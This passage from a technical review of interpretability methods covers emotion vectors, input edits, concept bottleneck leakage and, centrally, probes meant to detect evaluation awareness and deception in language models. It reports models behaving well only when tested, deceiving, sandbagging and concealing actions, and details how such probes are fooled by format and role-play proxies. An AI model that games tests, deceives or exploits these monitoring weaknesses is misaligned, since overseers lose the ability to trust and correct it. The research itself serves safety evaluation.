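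In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the dose test and the preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model with public weights. Six prompts and four emotions gave 24 trends, of which 19 went in the expected direction. Twenty of the 24 were strong, with an absolute rank correlation above 0.7. At least one strong trend went in the wrong direction, since five trends did and only four were weak. The four emotions are related, so the 24 trends are not independent. Still, the main result of the dose test replicates fairly well in Llama.

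The preference result did not replicate in Llama, where the correlation was −0.96 instead of 0.85. Adding the vectors that went with preferred activities lowered the scores. The changes were also small, between about −5 and +1 points. Hong suggests that positive emotions make Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which pulls down the average. Whatever the reason, the two models' vectors respond similarly to the input but affect the output differently.

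Other replications looked at how the vectors relate to one another but did not repeat the dose test. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found that the vectors in Gemma 2 27B are arranged much as in Claude, with pleasant and unpleasant emotions at opposite ends of the main axis. But at least 52 percent of the vectors were most active on tokens that don't express a concept by themselves. Even in documents containing the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. The most activating word is therefore a poor guide to what a vector represents. This doesn't refute the emotion account, because language models often gather information about a passage at punctuation marks and other neutral tokens.

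van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found the same pleasant-to-unpleasant axis in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The second axis, which in Claude runs from low-energy to high-energy emotions, depended on the stories. Its correlation with human ratings reached 0.45 when Gemma had written the stories but no more than 0.21 when Apertus had. Some of what an emotion vector captures may therefore come from the texts used to build it.

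### Inputs written by people and by generators

Making good edits takes a lot of work. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and leaving everything else alone. For example, a review that praised the lobster and complained about the waiter might be edited to criticise both. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text for all four aspects, so researchers can spot an edit to the food that also changed the impression of the service.

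Abraham and colleagues used the collection to study whole classifiers. They measured how much an aspect affects a classifier's output by comparing its outputs on the original and edited reviews, then checked whether several explanation methods could predict these differences. Most did no better than a simple baseline, which looked up a different real review with the desired combination of aspects and used the classifier's output on that. The same pairs of reviews could be used to test a single component by comparing its activations instead.

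Generative models can now produce such inputs easily. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) hypothesize what a neuron in an image classifier detects, then use an image generator to produce pictures of it. Their *activation rate* is the share of generated images on which the neuron is more active than on 99 percent of real images. For one neuron, the activation rate was 26 percent for the hypothesis "small round beards" and 98 percent for "curly dense coat", so they rejected the first and kept the second.

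On a standard image classifier, the concepts found by this method had an average activation rate of 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for the best earlier method. Part of the gap arises because the method discards hypotheses with low activation rates before averaging the rest. Without that step, the average was 73 percent, still clearly better than the earlier method.

However, the activation rate is measured only on inputs that contain the concept. Most generated pictures of a curly coat probably show a dog, so a dog detector could also score highly. Completing the crossed design would require generating pictures of other animals with curly coats and of dogs with smooth coats.

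### How edits go wrong

An edit can change more than the experimenter intended. Removing the accents from "Le café est fermé" turns "fermé" (closed) into "ferme" (firm or farm). It may also change how the tokenizer splits the words. If the activation falls, the cause could be the lost accents, the odd meaning or the unfamiliar tokens. Experimenters can reduce this problem by making the same change in several ways, such as also testing French sentences that naturally have no accents.

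Edited inputs can also look artificial, and a component may behave differently on them because the model rarely or never saw anything similar in training. The drawn curves produced activations far outside the usual range, but the agreement between drawings and photographs made the curve results convincing. Ji and colleagues tested their method on a classifier trained on satellite images, which look very different from the generator's pictures. The average activation rate was 75 percent, compared with 84 percent for a similar classifier trained on photographs of ordinary scenes. A low score on generated inputs may therefore reflect a problem with the inputs rather than the hypothesis.

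The hardest problem is a proxy that nobody listed. For example, the curve neurons turned out to respond to short lines sticking out at right angles from a curve, which nobody had predicted. One of the team's guesses at the reason was that many real curves, such as wheels and clock faces, have spokes or markings. In the next layer, a neuron that looked like a detector for upward-facing curves turned out to respond to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

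The dose test may have the same weakness, because the danger increases along with the fear that a person would feel. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that emotion vectors may generally follow situations instead of emotions. A story about desperation usually leaves its character with few options, and the "desperate" vector may represent that lack of options. As evidence, Peiris cites an episode in which a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, tried to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" vector became less active once the model settled on a trivial approach, and its "satisfied" vector became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof.

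This fits the situation account, but also the emotion account, since people feel satisfied with wrong answers when they think they are right. A crossed set of stories would be more informative, with some describing a calm character in a hopeless situation and others a desperate character who has plenty of options. Peiris proposes a different test, measuring the emotion vectors during episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing. If the vectors stayed flat while sparse-autoencoder directions for concealment were active, monitoring them would miss this kind of behaviour. That would be important to know, but it wouldn't show what the "desperate" vector represents.

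### Passing every cell doesn't establish use

A component can get all four cells right, follow every graded series and pass every proxy test anyone can think of, and the translator may still not use it. Input edits can't settle this even if the translation changes along with the activation. An edit reaches every part of the model at once, so some other component that also detects French may have changed the translation. The curve drawings likewise didn't show what the rest of InceptionV1 does with the curve neurons. The team studied this in later work, which included rebuilding the neurons by hand.

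Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, found that removing directions that predict sentiment well can have little effect on a model's own sentiment classification. They extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models and trained a probe to tell positive from negative tweets using only the activations along those directions. The probe was right 89 percent of the time for one model and 91 percent for the other. When the models classified tweets themselves with the directions removed, accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when the researchers removed random directions and changed the activations by the same amount. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in both models, too small to distinguish from chance. The models may also hold the same information in other directions, so the small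 loss doesn't prove that they ignore these eight.

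## Detectors that turned out to follow a proxy: evaluation awareness and deception

Safety researchers have trained probes to detect from a language model's activations whether the model has recognised a test and whether it is deceiving its user. In each case, the component under test is the direction that the probe reads, and the claim is that activity along this direction follows the concept. Several of these probes did well on new datasets but failed on inputs edited to separate the concept from a proxy.

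### What evaluation-awareness probes seemed to read

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a safety test could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this ability in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They averaged the model's activations over testing contexts and over real-use contexts, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They scored each prompt by its average activation along that direction.

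Nguyen and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen real-use prompt. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the order is reversed. The probe they chose reached 0.816. Classifiers that used only the prompt's length or only its number of special characters reached 0.584 and 0.598, so they concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness. The probe also classified 94 percent of the prompts in one safety dataset and all of those in another as tests, which they took as a sign that safety tests look artificial to models.

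The two simple classifiers rule out two proxies, but not the layout of a typical benchmark question, with its lettered options and fixed headings. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts classified as tests often contained more formatting, and that the probe scored maths questions from real users as test-like if they resembled benchmark problems.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe built from simple contrasting prompts generalises to benchmarks it wasn't built from. The probe could still be responding to prompt format rather than to evaluation awareness, because benchmarks tend to look alike.

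### Crossing context with format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the two with a crossed design. The table shows the share of prompts in each cell that two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

| Context and format | Source of the prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | Three standard benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
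| Test, casual format | First lines of dialogues from a reasoning test | 0% | 100% |
| Real use, casual format | First messages of real chats | 0% | 0% |
| Real use, benchmark format | Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Devbunova trained the standard probe only on the first and third rows, where context and format always go together. The probe classified over 99 percent of those prompts correctly. Across all four rows, weighted equally, it was right 51 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The result was nearly the same at every layer she reported.

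She also checked other explanations. The benchmark prompts were originally much longer than the chat messages, so she matched the lengths of the two training sets. The standard probe classified almost none of the chat messages as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone with the same layout, so formal language wasn't the cue. In a first version of the data, the model that rewrote chat messages to change their layout had sometimes filled in an answer, and the probe classified only 55 to 70 percent of the resulting messages as tests. The figure rose to about 94 percent once she removed the answers, which had hidden part of the proxy's effect.

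The paired probe used examples from all four rows, labelled by context, and made few mistakes on held-out prompts. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts the label. But the paired probe could have achieved the same results by recognising chat topics, because the real-use prompts in both formats come from the same collection of chats. A single line of dialogue also contains little to show that it belongs to a test. In addition, the paired probe classified none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests. The standard probe's failure is therefore better established than the paired probe's success.

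### The same test on open models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused Devbunova's design to study 37 models with public weights. They first asked the models themselves whether chat transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On 5,733 prompts from the crossed design, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491, because both treated almost everything in benchmark format as a test.

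Devbunova's standard probe was trained on different prompts from the one by Nguyen and colleagues. Nayan and colleagues came closer to a direct check by building probes with the earlier method for ten Gemma models and scoring them on the crossed prompts. The AUROC was between 0.631 and 0.752 at each model's best layer, and between 0.459 and 0.601 when averaged over layers. The best-layer scores are inflated if those layers were chosen for scoring highest on these same prompts, but they leave open the possibility that some layers carry a weak signal of context.

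Nayan and colleagues argue that the models do represent context independently of format. As evidence, they report that a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts, even as the model's own accuracy fell from 58 to 34 percent. However, these rewrites added the same text to every prompt, such as an instruction to answer in a certain data format, so any existing differences between test prompts and real-use prompts remained. The result shows that the probe still works when text is added, but not that it ignores format.

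The measures also showed little agreement, and only 1 of 15 correlations between them was significant. A model's score on the chat transcripts did not correlate significantly with its score on the crossed prompts, or with how well a probe could read the distinction from its activations.

Format may matter less in larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to explain why a prompt looked like a test. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90 percent of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion weights, but about 60 percent for models with around 12 billion. The models' stated reasons may differ from what drove their answers. Still, finding that a detector in an 8-billion-weight model follows format doesn't show that a much larger model lacks a real test detector.

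### Sarcasm, recital and other harmless falsehoods

Deception probes have a similar problem. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published two such probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained one on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play in which a character had a reason to lie or tell the truth. They acknowledged that the probes might respond to the topic of deception instead of deception itself.

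Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested both probes on responses that were often false but deceived no one. In some responses, the model was openly sarcastic, played a game of "wrong answers only", or spoke as a medieval peasant or an alien. In others, it recited an actor's line, such as a student's false excuse for late homework, or translated or paraphrased other characters' lies.

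All of these responses counted as honest, so every alarm was false. The sarcasm, "wrong answers only" and recital tests set off both probes in 87 to 100 percent of cases. The medieval peasant test set off the role-play probe in 96 percent of cases but the instruction probe in only 4 percent. In the alien, paraphrase and translation tests, false alarm rates stayed below 36 percent.

The high rates show that these probes don't detect an intention to deceive, since reciting a line from a script involves no attempt to mislead. The low rates are harder to interpret. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so a probe for false statements would also give a low score there. The example translation includes remarks by the translator. The probe's score is an average over the whole response, so these remarks may dilute the signal from the translated lie.

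### Lie detectors and what they confuse with truth

Whether a false statement in role-play counts as a lie depends on the definition. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as any answer that contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary helpful assistant, because users see the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. Its data therefore labels false statements as lies when the model plays a medieval physician who believes them, while the data of Gupta and colleagues labels such statements as honest when the model plays a medieval peasant. A perfect detector of false statements would pass the first test and fail the second.

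Their dataset contains 8,916 answers from three models playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther, an astrologer and a Harry Potter wizard. For each question, the model gave a correct answer as itself and a false one in character. Most of the earlier probes separated the two kinds of answer fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, while every true answer followed an ordinary instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting which instruction the model had received.

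To remove this cue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character instruction. They then built three further tests, each of which reverses the usual link between truth and one possible proxy:

- *Likelihood*: a quiz rewards wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the more likely continuation.
- *Persona belief*: the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but it may agree or disagree with her.
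- *Compliance*: the model must put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between a correct "(13)" and an incorrect "[11]".

In these tests, a probe that follows the proxy ranks false answers above true ones and scores close to 0. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
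|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions with a forced wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

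Compliance skewed the outputs of almost all the earlier probes. The one exception scored 0.956 on the compliance test but 0.000 on persona belief, so it was no better as a lie detector. The third probe in the table shows why several tests are necessary. Its output barely changed when both answers followed the same instruction, yet it ranked almost every pair in the compliance test in the wrong order.

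The last row is the new probe. Its training data include questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, asked after the model is told to answer "No" to everything. "Yes" is labeled "honest", although it disobeys the instruction and the model assigns it a very low probability. These examples separate truth from both compliance and likelihood, so the perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. The scores on the role-play answers are more informative, since the training data contained no role-play characters. Adding the questions with the "No" instruction, which introduced no new subject matter, raised the AUROC with a shared instruction from 0.885 to 0.975.

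The new probe is unreliable in some settings. For Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC was only 0.693 on the wizard's answers with a shared instruction. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three proxy tests but 0.171 on the role-play answers with a shared instruction, so it must be following another proxy that nobody has identified.

### Perfect aliasing

Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the model got wrong as an ordinary assistant, so the truth and the model's usual belief always match in the new probe's data. Their results therefore can't show which of the two the probe follows, which would matter when a model is honestly mistaken.

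Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls such complete agreement between two labels *perfect aliasing* and studies it in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip when reporting to a rival.

| Listener | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

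Each conversation has activations *x*, a secret bit *t* and a prescribed answer *a*. A fitting method takes a list of pairs (*x*, label) and returns a rule *s*(*x*) that scores each conversation. If a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally conversations (the first two rows), *t* = *a* in every example. The list with truth labels is then identical to the list with answer labels, so any method returns the same rule for both. More ally conversations, a more flexible classifier or a check on held-out ally conversations can't reveal which label the rule will follow in conversations where *t* and *a* differ.

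With rivals, *a* = 1 − *t*. The AUROC for truth is the probability that a conversation with *t* = 1 gets a higher score than one with *t* = 0, counting ties as half. For the prescribed answer, the two groups swap places, so

AUROC(*a*) = 1 − AUROC(*t*).

A probe that scores 0.006 as a truth detector on rival conversations therefore scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Jayabahu found the 0.006 score, averaged over three training runs, in a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained information about the truth. Someone who knew only the 0.006 score might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

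The argument doesn't predict which label an ally-only probe will follow. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In another experiment, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. One was trained on conversations with the same system instruction as the test, and the other on conversations with a different instruction.

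Mixed training works because neither the prescribed answer, the listener, nor any weighted sum of the two matches the secret bit across all four rows. In Jayabahu's comparison, the mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, so its advantage may not come entirely from separating the labels.

Training a probe on mixed contexts rules out a coincidence only if some of those contexts break it. The digit in the prompt equals the secret bit in all four rows, so the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of that digit. Jayabahu therefore had the model work out the bit from two quantities and a rule for comparing them. The mixed probe then did no better than guessing up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, whereas it could read a bit stated in the prompt by layer 4, so here it probably reads something the model has computed. But none of the tested models deceived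 reliably in this version, so the result doesn't fully cover the original case. Mixed training also needs labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

Devbunova's standard probe is another example of perfect aliasing, because context and format coincided in every training prompt. The accent proxy for French is a milder case, because accents and French did not match in some of the sentences.

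### Deception may be several things

Even a probe that clearly fails doesn't show that the model lacks a usable signal. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that researchers have been looking for one signal when there are several. They trained probes with different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, aimed at types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the factual statements used.

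Across ten datasets, the usual instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset reached 0.797. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the score rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

The comparison favours the specialised probes, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each one by its score on the same dataset used to test it. Two other results suggest that part of the probes' lead is real. A probe chosen on half of a dataset came first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. On artificial datasets for 16 types of deception, the matching probe beat the usual one in 12 cases. But it was among the top three in only 8, so the probes also overlap a good deal in what they detect.

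Natarajan and colleagues think the instructions matter so much because the probes detect an intention to deceive. Their data don't settle this, because the two groups of training examples differ only in the instruction, so the probes could instead be detecting that the model was told to deceive. One of their examples fits the explanation that they detect the instruction better. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson had instructions that encouraged it to play down facts such as the company's knowledge of a software fault. The model truthfully admitted that the company had known, and the usual probe flagged the admission as deceptive.

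*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports good results with a more specific probe, which reads the activations after the question "Did you respond truthfully?". For a model with the hidden goal of underperforming at maths, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the previous turn contained an example of that behaviour. The method resembles the "Did you lie?" probe that failed on role-play with a shared instruction, so it would be worth running the same test on this probe.

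*AgentDecept* (2026) uses separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation by AI agents. The falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed records of Gemini's actions. It can therefore detect signs of falsification in the records, but it has no access to Gemini's internal processing.

### What a tester can copy

In most of these cases, the training label coincided with something simpler, and the first validation data contained the same coincidence. A tester can check for this before training anything by making a table like the one for the secret bit, with a column for the concept and one for each suspected proxy. If two columns match in every row, the data need new rows in which they differ. Some of these should come from sources that the training data don't use, so that a probe can't pass by recognising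 the source, as Devbunova's paired probe might have done.

Gupta and colleagues recommend adding harmless examples that share the concept's surface features. For a deception probe, these should include sarcasm, fiction and honest mistakes, with a stated rule for whether role-play counts as deception.

Jayabahu advises researchers who compare prompts or models to apply one fixed probe to all of them and report its results alongside those of probes trained separately for each. Otherwise, a difference between two probes can be mistaken for a difference in what the model represents.

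Finally, a monitor needs a threshold, and a probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the one chosen. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 57 percent of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 19 percent when it allowed them on 1 percent.

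## Setting the concept's value by hand

A concept intervention, unlike an input edit, changes only the component under test. The experimenter overwrites the number that stands for the concept, lets the rest of the model run, and compares the new output with the original. This is easiest in a model designed to have one number for each named concept.

### Models with one value per concept

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays and to identify birds. A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first stage, *g*, learns from expert labels to turn an image *x* into one value per concept, such as bone spurs or narrowing of the joint space. The second stage, *f*, computes the answer, *f*(*g*(*x*)), from these values alone.

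Suppose a small version has two concepts, narrowing and spurs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes severity as 2 × narrowing + spurs. For one x-ray, the first stage outputs 0.2 for narrowing and 0.9 for spurs, so the severity is 1.3. A radiologist notices that the apparent spur is an imaging artefact and sets the spur value to 0. The severity falls to 0.4, so the spur value contributed 0.9 to the original severity.

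This result is about the model and doesn't show what causes arthritis. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling might predict arthritis well without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling value could then improve the model's answer, even though making a knee swell would not give the patient arthritis.

On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models, which must make their predictions through named concepts, had a slightly smaller error than an ordinary model (0.418 compared with 0.441). On the birds, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9 percent of pictures, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary model.

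Koh and colleagues note that a correction is only meaningful if the model's concept values match the true concepts, and they check this by measuring accuracy on labelled images. The bird models predicted about 97 percent of the concept labels correctly. But these labels came from a majority vote within each species, so a crow with hidden wings was still labelled as having black wings. A first stage that recognised the species and looked up its usual attributes would score very well without detecting wing colour.

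Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, give an example of a bottleneck model that seems to use the wrong evidence. When they covered the parts of a bird relevant to certain concepts in one picture, several of those concepts' scores went up instead of down, yet the model still named the species correctly. The example illustrates a general limit of setting values by hand. The intervention starts after the first stage has computed the concept value, so it can't show what drove that value.

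### When a concept value carries something else

A concept value can contain information beyond the concept, called leakage. The amount of leakage depends partly on how the two stages are trained. In *independent* training, the second stage learns from the true concept labels. In *sequential* training, it learns from the values produced by a finished first stage. In *joint* training, both stages learn together, so training can adjust the first stage's values to improve the final answer.

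Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with three independent numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The task is to say whether at least two of them are positive, but the model has concept values only for "*x* is positive" and "*y* is positive". These determine the answer when *x* and *y* have the same sign; otherwise, it depends on *z*. The best possible AUROC from the true concepts is 0.875, because a quarter of comparisons between a "yes" case and a "no" case end in a tie, which counts as half. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept values must have carried information about *z*. Each predicted the sign of *z* with an AUROC of about 0.75.

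An invented encoding shows how this can work. Suppose the value for "*x* is positive" takes four levels:

| | *z* positive | *z* negative |
|---|---|---|
| *x* positive | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| *x* negative | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Rounding these values always gives the correct sign of *x*, so the concept accuracy is 100 percent. The value for *y* is exactly 1 or 0, and the second stage answers "yes" if the *x* value plus 0.4 times the *y* value exceeds 0.75. This rule gives the right answer for all eight combinations of signs.

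When only *x* is positive, the *x* value is 0.6, so the model correctly answers "no". If an overseer who knows that *x* is positive sets the value to 1, the sum rises above 0.75 and the answer changes to "yes", which is wrong. The new value is true of *x*, but it erases the information about *z* that the second stage relied on. If the overseer sets both concept values to the truth in all eight cases, accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent.

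Leakage also occurs without joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a first stage to judge whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, using images that included neither. They then trained a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones using these two values. The correct answer to both questions is "no" for every image, which doesn't help separate odd from even, so accuracy should be 50 percent, but it was 69 percent. The first stage's estimated probability of a 4 differs among the other digits, so it contains some information about which digit is shown.

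Rounding each value to 0 or 1 removes much of this information. On one toy dataset in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), accuracy was 0.995 with unrounded values and 0.486 with rounded ones. But rounding does not remove all the information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together reveal more about an image than one might expect.

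### Scoring a full correction

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn the effect of corrections into a number. Their intervention score is

*S* = *A*(reference) − *A*(corrected).

*A*(corrected) is the model's accuracy after someone replaces every concept value with the true one. *A*(reference) is the accuracy of a second stage of the same design that was trained on true concepts. Subtracting *A*(corrected) from *A*(reference) excludes errors that the second stage would make even without leakage, for instance because it is too simple for the task. A score of zero means that the model is as accurate with true concepts as the reference is.

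The table compares pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy before any correction. "Probability" models pass a value between 0 and 1 to the second stage, and "raw score" models pass an unbounded number. The weight is how much predicting the concepts correctly counted in joint training.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented number table | Probability, weight 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
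| | Raw score, weight 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| Flat shapes | Raw score, weight 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| | Raw score, weight 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3D shapes | Probability, weight 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | Probability, weight 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Both models in the last pair get every concept and answer right on ordinary images, but correcting the concepts ruins one model's performance. Measuring accuracy on those images would not reveal this problem.

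Parisini and colleagues conclude that poor results after correction prove leakage, but good results do not rule it out. The *x*, *y*, *z* example shows why a good score is weak evidence against leakage. A second stage trained on the true signs of *x* and *y* can reach at most 75 percent accuracy, and the model also reaches 75 percent after correction. The intervention score is therefore zero, even though the concept value encodes *z*.

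A different measure does detect this case. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from true concepts. In the example, this is 100 − 75 = 25 percentage points. But this measure is always zero when the true concepts fully determine the answer, because the best possible accuracy is then 100% and no model can exceed it. The two measures miss different cases, and an experimenter can easily report both.

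Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage directly, as the extra information that a learned concept value has about the answer compared with the true concept. For a learned value *ĉ*, true concept *c* and answer *y*, the score is

max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)),

where *I* is mutual information and *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer. Its correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 in eight tests. In models that pass on probabilities or raw scores, leakage never fell to zero, however much weight training gave to correct concepts.

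The other half of their conclusion, that poor results prove leakage, does not always hold. Suppose a model has three concepts and should answer "yes" only if all three are present. It gives every present concept the value 0.7 and every absent one 0.3, and answers "yes" if the sum exceeds 1.9. The model is always right, and its values contain no information beyond the concepts. But if an experimenter writes in 1 for present and 0 for absent, two present concepts add up to 2, so the model answers wrongly for three of the eight combinations. The intervention score is 0.375 even though there is no leakage. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by writing in the values the model normally uses for "present" and "absent".

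### Can leakage be harmless?

Parisini and colleagues treat leakage as a safety problem. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts don't cover. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to grade. By their standard, a model is interpretable only if its answer can be traced to the meaningful concept values alone.

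*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that this standard is impractical because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.61 percent of birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.31 percent, and its accuracy also improved when someone corrected its concepts.

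He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let *C* be the true concepts, *Y* the answer, *X* the input, and *R* the residual part of the model's values, which a correction does not change.

- *Sufficiency*: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The residual part contains everything in the input that bears on the answer and that the named concepts miss.
- *Localisation*: what a concept adds to knowledge of the answer sits in the part of the model's values that a correction overwrites, and the other parts don't duplicate it.

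In the *x*, *y*, *z* example, the model keeps the information about *z* only in the number that the overseer overwrites, so overwriting that number erases it. If the model had kept it in a separate value, corrections to *x* would have left it intact.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by penalizing wrong answers during training when all named concepts are set to their true values. He compared the five most heavily weighted values for each bird species in the leaky model with those in the leak-free one. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, about as many as between two training runs of the leak-free model (4.45). Without the penalty, only 2.01 were the same. This is good evidence that the concepts have similar importance in the two models, though a user who sees the 22 concept values still can't tell what the other 500 contributed. He accepts this, but replies that a leak-free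 model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain the right answer either.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Requiring that the answer be traceable to named concepts rules out leakage by definition, but an experiment can test whether corrections help. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. Their team includes Espinosa Zarlenga and one of Parisini's co-authors.

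They first proved that corrections can raise the error by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. This is because both conditions concern what information the values contain, and neither limits how the second stage responds when a value changes. Espinosa Zarlenga had already said that, for this reason, the two conditions alone can't guarantee useful corrections, so the proof mainly makes his caveat precise.

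The experiments add a test of partial corrections, since a doctor or birdwatcher will usually correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, trained models on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the penalty for wrong answers after full correction, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error slightly. But in 91.2 percent of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than before the first correction.

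They then added a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the error. This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4 percent and hardly changed accuracy on uncorrected images. The harm was small. The largest rise in error along an order averaged 0.0054 on their measure with the first penalty alone and 0.0004 with both, and the percentages include orders with even a tiny rise. But the error is averaged over all test images, so an order with no harmful stage may still include corrections that make individual answers worse.

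Given these results, a full correction alone is weak evidence that leakage is harmless. A better test is to correct the concepts in many different orders and report the worst result along the way as well as the final one.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Leakage occurs when a concept value carries other information along with the intended concept. The value can also represent something else entirely while the model still gets the right answer, which is called a reasoning shortcut. Shortcuts are a particular risk when training labels cover only the final answers. Researchers have studied them mainly in neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network outputs concepts and fixed rules compute the answer from those concepts.

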